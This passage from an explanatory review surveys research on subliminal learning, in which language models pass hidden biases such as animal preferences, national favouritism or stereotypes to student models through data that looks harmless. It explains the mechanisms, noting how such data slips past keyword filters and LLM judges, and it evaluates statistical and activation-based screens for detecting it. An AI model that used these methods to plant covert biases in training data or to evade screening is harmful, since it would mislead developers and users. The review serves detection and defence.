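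Such pairings are accidents of one model's weights, which would explain why the numbers don't affect other models. But when Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data, the preference still passed to students. Blank and colleagues also report that students of a teacher that prefers cats never name the cat as their *least* favourite animal, which they should sometimes do if training had merely made the word "cat" more likely.

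Schrodi and colleagues instead point to **divergence tokens**, the places where teachers with different biases would produce different next tokens. For example, after "285, 574," the most likely next token might be 3 for a teacher biased toward owls and 8 for one biased toward cats, while both would put the next comma in the same place. Divergence tokens are rare, but when the researchers excluded them from training, the effect disappeared.

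A developer can't find divergence tokens by reading the data, because nothing about an individual 3 is unusual. To find them, the developer needs the model that wrote the data and a guess at its bias, so that they can compare the model's choices with those of an unbiased copy. Divergence tokens also don't explain why learning to write 3 makes a student prefer owls.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

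*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a fragile by-product of training with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to a model. LoRA's rank determines how many independent directions of change those weights allow. In the main experiment, the researchers trained student models on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks.

The preference was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. For Qwen2.5, it peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared for every animal.

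It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf, at whichever rank gave the highest figure.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
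| Qwen | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

In the bottom row, the same kind of student named the wolf almost always or almost never, depending on the system prompt. A developer who trains a model with one system prompt and tests it with another could therefore miss a strong bias.

The title is too broad if it is meant to cover every kind of model. Kitkana and Arora's digit networks learned from the spare outputs without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. For language models whose training researchers can inspect, however, Blank and colleagues agree that adjusting all the weights prevents the effect. This might not be specific to hidden signals, since openly poisoned examples in *PoisonForge* also had much less effect when the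 researchers adjusted all the weights.

The two groups disagree about other conditions for the effect. Blank and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1, but the LoRA study did not. Blank and colleagues also found that students acquired a preference only with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the adjustment to each weight separately. They say the LoRA study produced the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but they could not reproduce that result.

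### A prompt that works like a vector

As a language model reads, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a **steering vector**, to the activations can change the model's behaviour, for example by making it talk about cats. Blank and colleagues propose that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

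The teacher's vector is the average difference in the model's activations with and without the cat prompt, measured over many instructions. The student's vector comes from comparing its activations before and after training. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its vector pointed increasingly in the same direction as the teacher's.

They then intervened on both models:

- When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, the numbers it wrote passed on almost none of the preference.
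- When they added the vector without any prompt, the numbers did pass on the preference.
- When they undid the change along the student's vector after training, more than half of its preference disappeared.

The account also predicts which preferences students will acquire. The researchers tested 16 animals, and students generally learned to prefer those whose vectors strongly affected the original model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students acquired no preference for those animals.

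This helps to reconcile the two explanations. A vector for loving cats makes a model mention cats and probably changes its tone, and other models would detect these effects. It also changes which digits the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A filter that permits only numbers removes the first kind of effect and leaves the second. A filter for ordinary prose can remove the name "Britain" but not every trace of tone and theme, so both kinds of effect may survive.

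In a further test that supports this, Blank and colleagues checked whether adding a model's own vector for a trait made the model better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait. It usually did when the same model had written the text. But adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. In Qwen, the student's vector reproduces only part of the preference for cats, and removing it leaves some of the preference. They mainly studied number sequences and prompted teachers, so it is unclear whether one vector also explains the love of Britain in *Phantom Transfer*.

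### How weak associations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe how harmless examples could combine to produce a bias. Their theory, called **log-linearity**, starts from an approximation:

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under system prompt s. On the right, φ(s) is a list of numbers representing the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length representing the prompt and response. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Each list has roughly 10,000 numbers, which is very few compared with the number of texts a model could read or write.

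The effect of a system prompt on one response is then

score = log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s) − φ(∅)⟩

where ∅ means no system prompt. Take the earlier answer "Pack a raincoat and take the earlier train", and let s be "You love the United Kingdom". If the log probability is −12.00 without s and −11.97 with it, the score is 0.03, which means that s makes the answer about 3% more likely. No reader would call the answer pro-British, but it leans very slightly that way.

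Fine-tuning raises the probability of every answer in the data. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show that, under the approximation, this pushes the model in the direction of the sum of all the ψ lists. The parts unrelated to Britain point in many directions and partly cancel. If they are random, their total grows only with the square root of the number of examples. The small parts that favour Britain point the same way, so their total grows in proportion to the number of examples. With a hundred times as many examples, the push toward Britain is a hundred times as large, but the random push only ten times. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had received the system prompt.

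Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the theory on existing datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They selected pairs that scored highly for a chosen system prompt and removed those that openly concerned it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes one experiment in which the prompt expressed a love of an animal and the remaining data never mentioned that animal. After training, one model warned of "the elephant in the bushes" when giving advice on household budgets. No biased teacher wrote these examples, so a developer can't rule out the problem just by knowing that people or reputable models wrote the data.

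The effects also passed between model families, as the shared-association explanation predicts. Syla and Li attribute this to the ψ lists being roughly the same in different models, which the theory assumes. That assumption seems reasonable for ordinary sentences, since models learn from similar text, but it evidently fails for number sequences. The same arithmetic could still apply there, but only one model, or its close relatives, would share the lists.

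Some biases may spread more easily because the student already has a tendency toward them. Cho and colleagues tried reversing the stereotypes they gave the teacher. When the teacher was told that Black people are academic, its stories raised the share of students' answers judged biased by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 50 for the original stereotype. They take this to suggest that fine-tuning mostly amplifies what a model picked up in pre-training.

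### A toy calculation

Small biases across many answers add up to bias the student, and adding them up can also help a developer detect the bias. In this invented case, every answer in the supplier's data has a score for how much it favours the United Kingdom. The biased answers score 0.02 standard deviations higher on average than clean answers, and the scores are otherwise independent.

No single answer stands out. A threshold that flags 5% of clean answers would flag 5.2% of the biased ones, so a flagged answer could almost as easily have come from a clean dataset. But averaging many scores reduces the random variation. The standard error, or how far an average typically strays by chance, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of answers.

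| Answers averaged | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 52,000 | 4.6 |

A difference of 4.6 standard errors would almost never arise by chance. A comparison of whole datasets could therefore detect a bias that a keyword list, or an LLM judge that reads one answer at a time, can miss. This may partly explain why judges reading single answers found so little in *Phantom Transfer*. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, which also suggests each example carries very little of the signal.

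The calculation treats the clean average as known exactly. If the developer has only 52,000 clean answers to estimate it from, the difference falls to 3.2 standard errors. A bigger problem is that the supplier's answers may differ from the clean ones for reasons unrelated to bias. If the supplier's answers are unusually short, and short answers happen to score 0.05 standard deviations higher, the comparison will show a difference of 11 standard errors even if there is no bias.

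Mixing biased answers with unbiased ones also hides the shift. If only a tenth of the answers are biased, the difference falls to about 0.5 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from chance. The developer also needs a score for the right target, since a score for favouring the United Kingdom may not reveal a bias toward Stalin.

### Scoring a dataset for a suspected bias

Cho and colleagues used log-linearity to screen datasets for bias. To test for the belief that Muslims are dangerous, they measured how much the sentence "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous" raised the log probability of each answer, and averaged the results over the dataset. They did the same with 20 harmless sentences of similar form, such as one that calls volcanoes powerful and unpredictable. They flagged the dataset if the average for the biased sentence was more than three standard deviations above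 the mean for the harmless ones.

Using harmless sentences avoids the need for a clean dataset, because every sentence is tested on the same answers. Short answers should affect all 21 averages similarly.

The researchers screened 24 biased datasets, half creative writing and half code, and 12 datasets they had generated without a biased prompt.

| Stereotype about | Biased datasets flagged | Neutral datasets flagged |
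|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Black people | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Poor people | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Men | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 24 | 0 of 12 |

The screen's recall was 62.5% on data from which a keyword filter and a judge had already removed every reference they could find. It raised no false alarms on 12 neutral datasets, but this is too few to establish a low false positive rate, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

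Cho and colleagues write that the screen is better at finding biases that pass more strongly to students, but the stereotype about men doesn't fit this pattern. Across the same kinds of data, it raised students' scores by an average of 13.5 points, compared with 9.5 for the stereotype about Black people, yet the screen missed it in five of six datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias the screen misses will have little effect.

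To use the screen, our developer needs two pieces of information they may not have. The first is the suspected bias, including the target and the attitude. The developer could try 200 possible targets. The threshold is meant to keep the false positive rate under 0.5%, so a clean dataset would produce at most about one false alarm. The second is which model wrote the data. Cho and colleagues had each model score its own answers, because models from other families gave high scores to every sentence and flagged neutral data. A developer who doesn't know the supplier's model, or can't read its probabilities, would have to find another way to calibrate the test.

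*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method meant to find hidden traits without a suspected target. SALVE works backwards from the data to a prompt that reflects the trait. It succeeded on preference data selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, including when the effect passed between different models. A developer could read the recovered prompt and search or test for whatever it names.

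### Screening with internal activations

A developer can also score text by the activations it produces in a model. To test for a bias toward the United Kingdom, the developer would run the model with and without a prompt to love the country and average the difference in activations to get a vector for the bias, as Blank and colleagues did for cats. The developer would then run the supplier's answers and clean answers through the model and compare how far their activations lie in that direction.

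Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a screen of this kind in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They used the model's own answers to the same prompts as the reference, so the developer doesn't need a separate clean dataset. The method can score both whole datasets and single examples. But the main traits they studied were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, so their results don't show how well it would detect a liking for one country. Blank and colleagues also mention a 2026 method by Wang and colleagues for predicting, before training, which biases a model will learn from data that look harmless.

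A developer could also train a model on the data and examine how its activations change, as Blank and colleagues did. They found that the change resembled the teacher's vector much more closely after training on biased numbers than after training on clean ones. They were trying to explain the effect, not screen data, so they report no error rates. Students trained on clean numbers still had a similarity of about 0.1, so a developer would need to train a second model on clean data to know what counts as high.

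Activation screens still require the developer to name the suspected bias, because the vector comes from a prompt that describes it. They also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell models as an online service seldom provide. If the signal depends on shared weights, the developer should run the screen on the model they intend to train, since quirks in the data that don't affect that model's activations are unlikely to bias it.
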